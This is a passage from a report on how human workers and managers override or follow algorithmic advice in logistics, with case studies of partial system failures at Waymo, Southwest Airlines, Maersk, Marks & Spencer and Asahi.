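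An update for power cuts also won't help much with the next unfamiliar disturbance. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, who wants regulators to demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure. That would mean paying for spare capacity that a company rarely uses. Waymo says it has improved its staffing for major incidents and now ranks problems by priority, but it did not tell the hearing how many people it had added.

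A California law required operators of self-driving cars, by 1 July 2026, to connect emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds. A company could meet this rule by staffing its hotline well and still leave its cars waiting for confirmation.

#### Pausing sooner

Waymo could also have reduced the number of cars on the road earlier by accepting no new trips while existing passengers finished theirs. Its incident manager told the hearing that it hadn't paused the service immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. The electricity company's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic. Both reasons are understandable, but a rule set in advance would make the decision easier. For example, the company could stop accepting trips in an area once waiting times for remote help passed a certain limit, regardless of when power was expected to return.

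Later events showed that a stopped car can develop new problems while it waits, including some that remote staff can't fix. Remote staff can answer a car's request for help in seconds, but they can't recharge its battery. During gridlock on the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, waiting Waymo cars ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours, according to Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*.

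Waymo acted earlier when heavy rain flooded parts of the city that November. According to an incident register entry, The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded junction, and water or some other fault disabled another elsewhere. The two events are hard to compare because a storm, unlike a substation fire, can be forecast, but reducing the fleet left fewer cars on the road that could get stuck.

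## When do logistics workers follow or override algorithmic advice?

Waymo's remote staff step in when a car signals for help. In most of logistics, the software makes a recommendation and a worker on site decides whether to follow it. The worker may overtrust the software and pass on its errors, or undertrust it, relying on it less than its performance warrants, and replace a good recommendation with a worse one. Laboratory experiments on complacency mostly test for overtrust, but field studies in logistics have found a good deal of undertrust as well.

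### What AI decides in logistics

A large retailer may use software for almost every routine decision between a customer's order and her doorstep. The people who can override it vary between companies, but a typical arrangement looks like this:

| Decision | Who can override it | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecasts | Demand planners | Days or weeks in all, but sometimes seconds per product |
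| Ordering and placing stock | Store or stock managers | Hours or days |
| Choosing a box | The packer | Seconds |
| Moving staff between areas | Floor managers | Minutes |
| Ordering the stops on a route | The driver | A moment at each stop |
| Sending vans out | Dispatchers, or contractors if their contracts allow it | Until the vans leave |
| Directing robots | Usually nobody for a single robot, though staff can stop an area | Seconds |

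People can be allowed to override software but lack the time to do it well. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes a British retailer whose four forecasters had to make more than 26,000 forecasts each week. Even if they did nothing else for forty hours, each would have about 22 seconds per forecast.

In 2025, Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot and that a new AI model, DeepFleet, would coordinate the robots and improve their travel time by 10%. Fortune (2025) reported that Vulcan, Amazon's first robot with a sense of touch, could do much of the picking and stowing, though Amazon was using it only on a limited scale. According to Amazon, Vulcan can handle about three-quarters of the types of items in its warehouses and defers to a person for help with the rest.

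Companies have also begun to use language-model agents, programs that plan and carry out steps towards a goal. Amazon's Project Eluna, for example, alerts operations managers to likely bottlenecks and recommends responses. Researchers have little field evidence on how people treat such advice. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested people working with a language model and conventional optimisation software, and compared those who controlled the decisions with those who only oversaw them. This was a laboratory experiment, so stock managers in a working warehouse may behave differently.

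### Packers who choose a larger box

In the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, software tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. According to slides from the Dutch logistics institute Dinalog, about three-quarters of these changes were to a larger box, and switching increased packing time by about 50%.

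Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of deviation. In an information deviation, the packer finds a better solution because she knows something the software doesn't, for example that a kettle is taller than its listed size. In a complexity deviation, the instructions would work, but the packer can't or doesn't want to follow them exactly, perhaps because the items fit only if she turns each one a certain way.

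Rather than try to change how packers behaved, the researchers used machine learning to predict which packages a packer would probably move to a larger box, and adjusted the software's recommendations for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. The experiment involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in 2018, according to the summary by Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022). Among the targeted packages, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Miller (2020) reports in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that the change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

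The method also wastes cardboard. With the old algorithm, packers moved only about 30% of the targeted packages to a larger box, so many of the packages that now get a larger box from the start would have fitted in the smaller one.

Software that anticipates overrides can also hide a fault. If the catalogue lists a kettle as shorter than it is, packers will keep moving it to a larger box, and a manager who asks why can correct the listing. If the software learns to recommend the larger box, packers stop switching, but the wrong measurement stays in the catalogue, and the software that plans the trailers may also use it. The autopilot that quietly corrected for a leaking fuel tank hid a fault in the same way. A company that adapts its software to overrides should find out why people make them.

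### Planners who change the forecast

Forecasts can be checked against later sales. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*: a British retailer and makers of food, medicines and cleaning products. In each company, planners could change the forecasts that software produced. Their changes improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Larger changes tended to help, but smaller ones often reduced accuracy, and decreases were much more likely to help than increases.

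*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier analysis of the same companies, shows how often planners moved the forecast in the right direction, separately for changes above and below the median size.

| Change to the forecast | Right direction, manufacturers | Right direction, retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller increase | 55% | 36% |
| Larger increase | 74% | 61% |
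| Smaller decrease | 63% | 77% |
| Larger decrease | 79% | 82% |

When the manufacturers' planners raised forecasts slightly, they did little better than a coin toss, and the retailer's planners did worse. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners need a good reason to make a large change, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. They may make small changes just to show they are doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings changed more of the forecasts that came up early, then let later ones through as they got tired.

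Among the manufacturers, lowering the forecast reduced the average error from 46.9% of actual sales to 26.6%, while raising the forecast increased the average error from 29.1% to 39.6%. But the median error after an increase fell slightly, from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a minority of very bad increases caused most of the rise in the average. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing may encourage.

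They also calculate that if the manufacturers had banned planners from raising forecasts, the planners' remaining changes would have reduced the average error by more than 20 percentage points, instead of 3.6. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the higher figure covers only the forecasts that planners would still have changed. Averaged over all the forecasts they did change, the improvement would have been about nine points, still more than double what they achieved. However, a ban would also prevent planners from raising a forecast to allow for a promotion that nobody had entered in the software.

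When the retailer's planners raised forecasts, they doubled the average error, from about 32% to 65%. However, the planners were often estimating how much stock they needed to avoid running out, rather than the most likely sales. A planner might raise a forecast from 500 units to 550 as a safety margin, which could be a sensible stock decision even if it makes the forecast less accurate. Nobody at the company had clearly defined what the planners were forecasting or worked out how large the margin should be, so the company couldn't tell good overrides from bad ones.

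The manufacturers' data also contain signs of overtrust. Planners left 3,174 forecasts unchanged, and these had an average error of 60.5%, compared with 37.5% for simply repeating the previous month's sales. The software's median error was lower, at 13.6% against 22.2%, so most of these forecasts were probably worth leaving alone, but a few had very large errors. Fildes and colleagues suggest that planners may have missed some cases where the latest sales figures justified a change. Planners have less time to find such cases when they spend it adjusting sound forecasts.

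More recently, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. The researchers found little evidence that planners made effective use of information the software lacked, and thought planners often reacted to irrelevant cues instead. A company could test this by recording the reason for every change and checking later which reasons led to better forecasts. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to record reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

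### When does a person know more than the software?

Overrides may be more useful for new products, because software has little sales history to predict demand from. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a car-parts retailer that let its merchants override a data-driven tool. The overrides significantly reduced profitability overall, but the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones.

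*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes a similar pattern at another large retailer. Managers improved forecasts when they selectively overrode the software in cases with little historical data or high uncertainty, but they could make them worse when they were responding to pressure from others or had the wrong incentives. This fits the forecasting research, in which people made their best changes when they had a strong reason and their worst when they were hopeful or wanted to look busy.

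People often depart from the software without such a reason. In a field experiment on automatic stock ordering, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that store managers kept postponing orders the software recommended and rushing to place orders it didn't. Some may also be reacting to the software's past mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people rely less on an algorithm after discovering it makes mistakes, according to a review by Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025) in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*. Researchers call this reluctance algorithm aversion. Giving people some control over the algorithm made them more willing to use it.

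The same review describes experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people took a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, which increased their errors. Averaging makes little sense when either the person or the algorithm has decisive information. On the night of the flood, a supervisor who compromises between the plan and her own judgment still sends half the trailers to a closed hub. She should override the plan completely for that hub and follow it elsewhere, unless she has a reason to doubt the rest.

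### Drivers who leave the planned route

Drivers override software more often than packers do, and they have more freedom to because they usually work alone. Li and Phillips (2018), in *Learning from Route Plan Deviation in Last-Mile Delivery*, studied a soft-drinks company in Mexico and the United States. Three out of four deliveries did not follow the planned sequence, according to an article in Supply Chain Management Review. The company's drivers were more likely to deviate and lengthen the route when they had more customers to visit. Other research cited in the same article, based on driver surveys, suggests that drivers tend to repeat familiar routes.

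Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul calculated the fastest order of stops for more than 54,000 delivery routes in Shanghai and compared it with the order followed by couriers for Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics arm. Couriers went to the next stop on the fastest remaining route 47% of the time. They did so 65% of the time with two packages left, but less than 30% of the time with fourteen or more left.

The couriers strongly preferred nearby stops, even when going there first made the whole route longer. In a model of their choices, a courier became more likely to choose another stop once the recommended one was about 37% further away in distance and time. On average, the routes they chose had a predicted travel time 91% longer than the fastest route, and the median was 54% longer.

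These figures probably overstate how much time couriers lost by ignoring advice. The researchers didn't know which navigation tools the couriers had, so some may never have seen the fastest route. They also chose the fastest route by minimising predicted times, which tends to favour legs whose times the model has underestimated. Couriers may also have had good reasons to take a slower route, such as avoiding a school street in the morning or reaching an office while someone was there to sign. Between 10% and 15% of packages in the industry need another delivery attempt, so a slower route could be better overall if more people are in when the courier arrives.

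Amazon has tried to learn from its drivers' deviations. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) describes a competition that Amazon organised with MIT because drivers often left its planned routes. Entrants received routes that experienced drivers had taken and tried to write software that would plan similar ones. Amazon's approach is compatible with the Shanghai results, because Amazon used routes from experienced drivers, whereas the Shanghai data included many beginners. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul found that deviations added more time when inexperienced couriers made them.

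### Are people and AI better together?

In logistics, as in many other fields, a person's involvement can make software's decisions worse. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

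When people were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was better alone, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. One group of experiments used similar methods for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

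Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This would explain why merchants' overrides could help with growing products and harm sales of mature ones, but the meta-analysis did not test this hypothesis. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive but far from statistically significant.

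The results varied greatly, and the tasks may not represent how companies use AI. The average also gives little information about partial failures. A planning system may make better decisions than its supervisor on 364 nights of the year and fail badly on the night of a flood. Over the year, the AI performs better alone, but a company that removed the supervisor's override for that reason would lose its best protection on the one night when she knows more. A company should therefore ask who is likely to be right in the current situation, and what evidence would show that the situation has changed.

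### Taking the choice away

Companies frustrated by overrides can try to limit them. *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (Shopifreaks, June 2026) summarised Business Insider's reporting on internal Amazon documents about staffing software. The software checks staffing about every three minutes and suggests moving workers from quiet areas to busy ones. The documents projected savings of nearly seven million labour hours a year, a figure Amazon called inaccurate.

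Amazon warehouse managers kept overriding staffing software. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, some complained that it treated a brief slowdown in packages as a reason to cut staff, or pulled workers away from urgent areas. One argued that it didn't account for which workers were physically suited to a task. His example compared a tall, heavy man with a short woman of 67, which also shows how easily local knowledge can mix with prejudice about age and build. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that some managers asked their superiors to switch off the staffing controls.

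Amazon's internal plans described "hard enforcement" of the recommendations as a goal for 2026. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software*, Amazon said that the story's premise was wrong and that the quotations came from an early planning document. It said it was testing the tools at a few US sites to inform managers rather than replace their judgement.

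These reports show that managers disagreed with the software, but not who was right. A manager on the floor may know that packages have slowed only because a truck is late. She may also want to keep more workers than she needs, because her superiors judge her on her own area rather than the whole building. Amazon could find out who is right by following the software on randomly chosen shifts, letting managers decide on the others, and comparing delays and labour costs. If it enforced the recommendations everywhere first, it would lose that comparison, and managers would have no quick way to correct a silent failure.

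### Quotas, monitoring and turnover

Even a worker with permission to override the software may have good reasons not to. Suppose a loader at the parcel hub has to handle 300 parcels an hour, and she notices coastal addresses going into an inland trailer. Reporting it takes her two minutes, in which she could have handled ten parcels. If she is right, her report may save the hub from misrouting another 300 parcels, which would take fifty hours to correct at ten minutes each. The report is worth her time to the hub if the chance that she is right is above 1 in 1,500. Stopping the belt for two minutes while sixty people wait would be worthwhile if the chance were above 1 in 25.

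The loader faces a different trade-off if the hub counts the lost parcels against her, because she is penalised for every false alarm while the hub benefits when she is right. According to a December 2024 report from the US Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, Amazon created a "culture of fear" by setting time limits for tasks, restricting idle time, tracking both daily and disciplining slow workers. Amazon disputed the report. The report covers speed and safety in general rather than software errors, so it is only indirect evidence about overrides, but a worker who fears discipline for a short pause is unlikely to stop and investigate a strange label.

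Monitoring can also corrupt the information that software uses. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul describe a study by Arora and colleagues in which drivers recorded deliveries as failed without attempting them. Drivers did this more often when earlier attempts at the address had failed or the customer seemed unlikely to complain. Software trained on such records may wrongly predict that nobody will be home at those addresses.

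Office workers also face pressure, but it may push them to override algorithmic advice rather than follow it. In an earlier study that Fildes and colleagues cite, 92% of forecasters at a multinational company thought that organisational politics influenced their forecasts. If a sales director expects a promotion to succeed, the planner will find it easier to raise the software's forecast than to defend it.

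High turnover leaves fewer people who know when the software is wrong. Kantor, Weise and Ashford (2021), in *The Amazon That Customers Don't See*, reported that Amazon's turnover among hourly workers was about 150% a year even before the pandemic, which implies an average stay of around eight months. In the Shanghai data, half of the couriers worked 12 days or fewer in the six months. New couriers followed the fastest route about as often as experienced ones but lost more time when they took another route, so turnover may make overrides worse without reducing how often they happen.

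Workers also need a trusted way to report problems. Fortune (2022) described a leaked memo, first reported by The Intercept, in which Amazon considered blocking posts on a planned staff messaging app if they contained words such as "union" or "restrooms". Workers who expect a company to filter their complaints may be slow to report a software fault.

Contractors who speak up can put their whole business at risk. Johnathon Ervin owned a company in Palmdale, California, that delivered packages for Amazon. When officials closed major roads during a record storm in the winter of 2023, he thought it was obvious that his drivers should stay home, according to *What Trump Delivered for Amazon* (Eidelson, 2026). He had the kind of local information that makes an override worthwhile. But a contractor who relies on one large customer may hesitate to refuse its work. How much control Amazon had over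 its contract drivers became the subject of a federal case.

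## What happened when logistics systems partly failed?

A winter storm also set off a failure of planning software at Southwest Airlines, which cancelled more than 16,700 flights over Christmas 2022 after it lost track of which crews could fly which aircraft. Southwest carries passengers, but a freight network has much the same scheduling problem, because drivers, vehicles and loads must be in the right place at the right time. A Senate hearing and a federal investigation followed, so this is one of the best-documented failures of planning software in transport, and the public knows more about it than about most failures in warehouses.

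### Southwest's crew scheduling

Southwest used separate programs to recover from disruptions. One, which employees called the Baker, found new routes for aircraft and passengers. Another, SkySolver, found crews for flights that had lost theirs.

In his Senate testimony, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023), Southwest's chief operating officer Andrew Watterson describes how the disruption spread. The airline cancelled almost every flight at Denver from the evening of 21 December to the morning of 23 December, and at Chicago Midway from midday on 22 December to the end of the next day. A quarter of its flight crews start and end their work at those two airports. Crews usually work three days at a stretch, so when a crew could not leave Denver on Thursday, its Friday and Saturday flights from other cities had no crew either.

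SkySolver could find replacements only if it had a current record of what each crew member was doing. After a cancellation, schedulers normally use the software to help repair each affected crew member's schedule. But Watterson told investors, according to a transcript published by MarketBeat, that the software could not repair a schedule once the person's next assignment had begun, so staff had to do it by hand. Manual repairs took longer, so more schedules went out of date while staff worked. By 24 December, the schedulers could not keep up.

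This partial failure came from degraded input. The software kept running, and the Baker kept producing routes for aircraft, but SkySolver lacked the records it needed. Staff could see that SkySolver was no longer finding crews, but some effects of the failure were harder to spot. Murray (2023), the president of the pilots' union, testified at the same hearing that pilots had found crew lists that were wrong because the systems had misassigned people or lost track of them.

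Schedulers fell back on pencil and paper. To match crews with aircraft, they first had to find out where everyone was, so crews had to call in. According to Murray, the phone lines jammed and crews spent hours on hold. The crews' hotel booking system could not handle so many late changes either, so some crews went without rooms and could not get the rest they needed before flying again.

Southwest had plenty of pilots but could not use the spare ones, because the shortage was in the scheduling office. By Murray's figures, between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers instead of flying the planes, and the airline operated 517 flights without passengers to get aircraft and crews back into position.

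On 26 December, Southwest decided to cancel about two-thirds of its flights for the next three days. This reduced the number of new changes and gave schedulers time to clear the old ones, much as a hub with a long queue of deferred cases can recover by taking in less work. The airline returned to a full schedule on 30 December with few problems. Murray objects that it cancelled any flight it thought had no crew, when nearly all of the cancelled flights had a captain and a first officer assigned. If he is right, poor information about crews made the cancellations more wasteful than necessary.

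#### Storm or software?

Watterson told senators that poor preparation for winter was the root cause, according to the U.S. Senate Commerce Committee's hearing transcript (2023). Southwest had too little deicing equipment, for example. Murray blamed outdated scheduling practices and years of neglect, and pointed out that other airlines had used SkySolver through the same storm without trouble. Neither man was neutral, since the airline faced a federal investigation and the union bargains with it over pay.

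Their accounts are compatible. The storm caused the first cancellations, and the scheduling process then turned a two-day closure of two airports into more than a week of disruption across the country. An earlier event supports the union's emphasis. In October 2021, thunderstorms in Florida led to more than 2,200 cancellations and cost the airline $75 million, and Murray says crew scheduling broke down then too. An organisation preoccupied with failure would have treated that weekend as a warning. In November 2022, Murray said on a podcast that Southwest was one thunderstorm away from a complete meltdown.

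Southwest Airlines' *4th Quarter 2022 Financial Results* reports that the breakdown reduced the airline's pre-tax result by about $800 million that quarter. Aviation Week's *Southwest Airlines Prepares For Next Winter With New Action Plan* reports that the airline expected to lose another $300 million to $350 million the next quarter as customers booked elsewhere.

Watterson told the hearing that a software update to close the gap would go live the next day, 10 February 2023. Southwest also improved its dashboard, which warns managers when operations approach set limits, and arranged for extra staff to help schedulers at the first sign of a backlog. Southwest Airlines (2023) announced that it had put its network planning and operations control teams under one senior leader and would upgrade the phone systems that had jammed.

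During storms in January 2024, crew problems caused only 2% of cancellations, according to AirInsight's *Southwest reports Q4 loss but full 2023 profit*. That low share is encouraging, but the storms may not have produced a backlog large enough to test the new software.

### Maersk after NotPetya

At Southwest, only one program stopped being useful, but the Danish shipping company Maersk lost nearly all its computing at once. On 27 June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukrainian tax-accounting software into Maersk's worldwide network. Chief executive Søren Skou said all the company's applications and data were unavailable for a while, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). The ships still sailed normally, but terminal staff needed the computers to know which containers to unload and where to send them.

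Staff easily noticed this failure because their screens displayed what looked like a ransom demand. They improvised with WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes. A company spokeswoman said of the response that "there's no benchmark for this."

Published accounts disagree about how much stopped. Skou said affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days, but the same newspaper reports that Maersk's Los Angeles terminal was closed from 27 June to 1 July. The Register's *NotPetya ransomware attack cost us $300m* (2017) states that the attack halted 76 terminals. That figure is doubtful, because Maersk's *2017 Annual Report* lists only 74 terminals for 2017 and 73 for 2016.

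Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, gave the best-known estimate of how much work people did by hand. He told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that volumes had fallen by only about 20% during the ten days it took to reinstall the company's systems, so people had handled the other 80%. He was praising his staff and gave no breakdown by port, but even rough estimates like this are rare.

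FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market* reports that the first important applications were running again about a week after the attack. Skou said business was back to normal after two weeks. Maersk put the effect on its profits at $250 million to $300 million. The attack also disrupted invoicing at Damco, Maersk's freight-forwarding arm, and contributed to its negative cash flow for the year. Even when a note on a container gets it onto the right lorry, someone has to enter the details later so that the company can send a bill.

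Luck helped Maersk recover. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the company had about 150 servers that controlled access to its network, each set up to copy the others. This protected Maersk if one server failed, but the malware wiped almost all the servers at once. One server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. Maersk's planned backups had the same weakness as a second crew member who relies on the same faulty aid. In its annual report, the company promised further protective measures but didn't describe them.

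### Two cyberattacks in 2025

Marks & Spencer, a British food and clothing retailer, switched off some of its own systems after attackers broke into its network in April 2025. It stopped taking online orders on 25 April and resumed them for some products on 10 June. It had no fallback for online sales, so customers had to go to a shop or buy elsewhere.

Marks & Spencer's shops stayed open, and staff managed food stocks manually. The company told investors in May that less food was available and that waste and logistics costs had risen. Shortages and waste are to be expected when people take over from software in ordering food that spoils within days, because any error in the size of an order soon leads to one or the other. The company expected the attack to reduce its operating profit by about £300 million before insurance and savings. Its general counsel, Nick Folland, later told a parliamentary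 hearing that other companies should be ready to work with pen and paper.

Asahi, a Japanese maker of beer and soft drinks, lost its ordering and shipping systems in Japan to ransomware on 29 September 2025. All six of its breweries there were producing beer again by 2 October, so it could soon make beer much faster than it could process orders. Staff took orders by phone and fax and wrote them down by hand. Electronic ordering began to return in December, and the company expected deliveries to be back to normal by February 2026.

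Asahi reported that its October beer sales in Japan were a little over 90% of the previous year's, while its soft-drink sales were about 60%. One reason may be that it restarted deliveries with a few popular beers, led by Super Dry. A clerk can process a large order for one product by hand far more easily than small orders for dozens.

Staff can write down orders when a system fails, but some functions, such as refrigeration, have no manual substitute. *When logistics tech fails, who keeps freight moving?* (Gibson, 2026) mentions a recent cyberattack on refrigeration systems at hundreds of French supermarkets, which forced retailers to throw away stock and temporarily close stores.

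### Wrong output while everything stayed online

In all these cases, people knew within hours or days that something had failed. Southwest's breakdown also produced a silent failure, which the U.S. Department of Transportation describes in *Order 2023-12-11* (2023). In December 2022, the airline built a website where passengers could request refunds by entering their name and confirmation code. If someone typed a zero instead of the letter O, the site treated the request as invalid and Southwest did not process it. Southwest could not follow up because the form did not ask for contact details. The site showed no error message, so thousands of people believed their refunds were on the way.

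Southwest also reused its confirmation codes, so in many cases it compared a passenger's name with that of someone else who had held the same code, and rejected a valid request. The investigators found these faults through complaints and an audit of the airline's records. Southwest told the department that the site had processed most requests quickly, and the order accepts this, but thousands of errors can easily go unnoticed when the overall success rate is high.

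The phone line had the opposite problem. It worked, but the hold music stopped and callers assumed they had lost the connection. Southwest had to drop thousands of calls to restore the music.

The best-known public case involving forecasting software is Nike's. In February 2001, Nike said that problems with new demand-planning software from i2 Technologies had left it with too many of some shoes and too few of others, costing it about $100 million in sales. i2 replied that Nike had not followed its advice on installing the software. According to a 2004 account in *CIO* magazine, Nike had dealt with the main problems by the autumn of 2000, but factories had already received the wrong orders. The software was also slow and sometimes crashed, so staff had some warning of problems.

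Target's failed expansion into Canada shows how bad data can cause problems even when software works as designed. In *The Last Days of Target* (2016), the journalist Joe Castaldo reported that only about 30% of the product data in the company's Canadian system was correct, compared with 98% or 99% in the United States. Some entries gave sizes in inches instead of centimetres. Warehouses overflowed while shops had empty shelves. Managers judged analysts on how many of their products were in stock, so some analysts switched off automatic reordering for missing items, which stopped the system from reporting them as missing. This improved the analysts' figures but hid a sign of the bad data from people who relied on those figures. Target announced in January 2015 that it would close all 133 Canadian stores, though poor locations and high prices also contributed to the failure.

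Neither company was using modern AI. There seems to be no equally well-documented public case of a machine-learning model misrouting, missorting or misforecasting goods on a large scale while every system stayed online. Such failures may not be rare, though, because companies have several reasons not to record or publish them.

A silent failure often looks like ordinary bad luck. When a parcel arrives a day late or a shop runs out of milk, nobody can tell from that one event whether a model was wrong. Staff may also correct the error on the spot, as Alibaba's packers did when they used a larger box, and leave no record of why.

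Even a company that finds the fault seldom has to tell anyone. Listed companies in the United States must disclose serious cyberattacks soon after they judge them to be material, but no similar rule covers a routing model that wasted fuel for six months. Investigators can legally demand records after a crash, but a company that fills a warehouse with the wrong goods usually handles the matter internally. The Southwest refund faults became public because passengers complained to a regulator that could audit the airline. The public record therefore contains far more cyberattacks and storms than wrong forecasts, and it can't be used to estimate how common wrong forecasts are.

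### Do partial outages do more harm than total ones?

Brian Kirst, chief operating officer of Synergy Logistics, claims that outages which stop only part of a warehouse often do more damage than complete ones. His company sells warehouse software that can keep running on a local computer when the internet connection fails, so it benefits if managers worry about such outages. FreightWaves' *Warehouses face $100K-hour downtime risk as cloud outages mount* reports his claim alongside a Synergy survey, which found that 84% of organisations had suffered at least one significant disruption in two years and estimated that downtime costs between $5,000 and $100,000 an hour. The article gives no survey figure comparing partial and total outages, and supports the comparison only with Kirst's remark that when one part goes down, it "creates doubt throughout the whole operation".

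Lucas Systems (2026), another warehouse software vendor, surveyed 114 American supply-chain executives, 51% of whom thought their automation was unprepared for unforeseen changes. With so few respondents, that figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points even if the sample was random. The company also counted labour shortages and sudden jumps in demand as disruptions, and did not ask whether partial outages were worse.

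No independent study seems to have compared partial outages with total ones, but Kirst could be right under some conditions. A manager who knows about a partial outage and can switch off whatever still works can turn it into a total one, and she would do so only if it left her better off. A partial outage should therefore be worse than a total one only when people don't recognise it, can't switch off the rest, or wait too long to decide.

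Suppose a fault at the parcel hub cuts the machines from 4,000 parcels an hour to 1,000, and staff can sort 1,500 an hour by hand. The supervisor waits three hours for a repair before switching to hand sorting, and the hub sorts 3,000 parcels in that time. If the machines had stopped completely and staff had started sorting by hand at once, the hub would have sorted 4,500. The partial fault leaves 1,500 more parcels unsorted than a total one because the supervisor had a reason to wait. If the faulty machines could still sort 2,000 an hour, waiting would have been the right decision.

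The real cases offer some support for this explanation. Southwest's crew scheduling was already overwhelmed on 24 December, but the airline did not decide to cut its schedule by two-thirds until 26 December. Waymo kept its cars in service for hours after the San Francisco power cut began. By contrast, Maersk's staff had no working system to wait for, so they turned to WhatsApp. Maersk still lost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cases differ too much in size and cause to show that partial failure did more harm than total failure. Kirst's claim is plausible for faults that are hard to see or seem about to end, but it has little support as a general rule.

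### Prepared and improvised fallbacks

| Case | What kept working | Fallback | Work it carried | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest | Aircraft-routing software, aircraft and most crews | Matching crews by hand, then a reduced schedule | About a third of flights for three days | Full schedule nine days after the storm began |
| Maersk | Ships | Messaging apps and paper notes | About 80% of volume, by the chairman's estimate | About two weeks |
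| Marks & Spencer | Shops | Manual stock management for food, none for online orders | Not published for food; no online sales | Over six weeks before online orders began to return |
| Asahi | Breweries, after a brief stop | Phone, fax and handwriting | Over 90% of usual beer sales in October, about 60% for soft drinks | About two months before electronic ordering began to return |

The figures for how much work each company kept doing measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the fallbacks. Southwest cut its schedule to clear a backlog, so it might have been able to operate more than a third of its flights. Asahi's sales figure covers a whole month, including the days when staff were still working out what to do.

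Southwest came closest to having a prepared fallback. It had reserve crews, and staff who were used to repairing schedules after a storm. It had not prepared for so many repairs, so a method that worked for dozens of crews failed for thousands. Maersk's use of messaging apps was plainly improvised. It is harder to say how much Marks & Spencer and Asahi had prepared, because companies rarely publish their emergency plans.

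Gibson describes a smaller fallback that City Logistics, a South African freight company, prepared in advance. Each driver's handheld device stores the day's route, customers and consignments, so drivers can keep delivering and recording signatures without a connection. The device sends the records when the signal returns, which avoids the kind of paperwork backlog Damco had. The article relies on the company's own account and gives no figures for how well this works.

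The stored route doesn't help once plans change. If a shop can't accept a delivery, the driver has to secure the cargo and wait for authorised staff to check with the client. Drivers must also confirm any new instruction through official channels, because a thief could send a false one during an outage. A prepared fallback can therefore be slower but safer than improvising with personal phones and messaging apps, as Maersk did, because improvised channels may have no such check.

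A written fallback plan may also fail when staff first try it. Jackson (2026), in *Plan for the day the automation fails in the warehouse*, warns that the simulations companies use to test new automation are often too perfect, with scanners that always read and conveyors that never jam. He sells warehouse software and offers no data, but Southwest's experience fits his warning. Its scheduling methods had coped with ordinary bad weather, and their weaknesses showed only in a much larger disruption.

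Published accounts of the four cases give little information on whether long-serving staff were decisive. The clearest report comes from manufacturing. When ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019, the BBC reported that some long-retired workers came back to help colleagues run production lines the old way. The accountants at AccComp had no such veterans to call on for the tasks their software had taken over, and had to work out the rules from old records.

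Maersk may have managed so well by hand because its industry had never fully stopped working that way. In the 2017 report, Snabe complained that the processes behind container shipping were still "largely manual, paper-based", and promised to digitise them. Many of the people who improvised that summer would have known what information they needed for each container and whom to ring for it. Digitising that work makes shipping cheaper and easier for customers, but fewer people will then know how to do it by hand in the next attack.

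## Which high-reliability practices suit AI-driven logistics?

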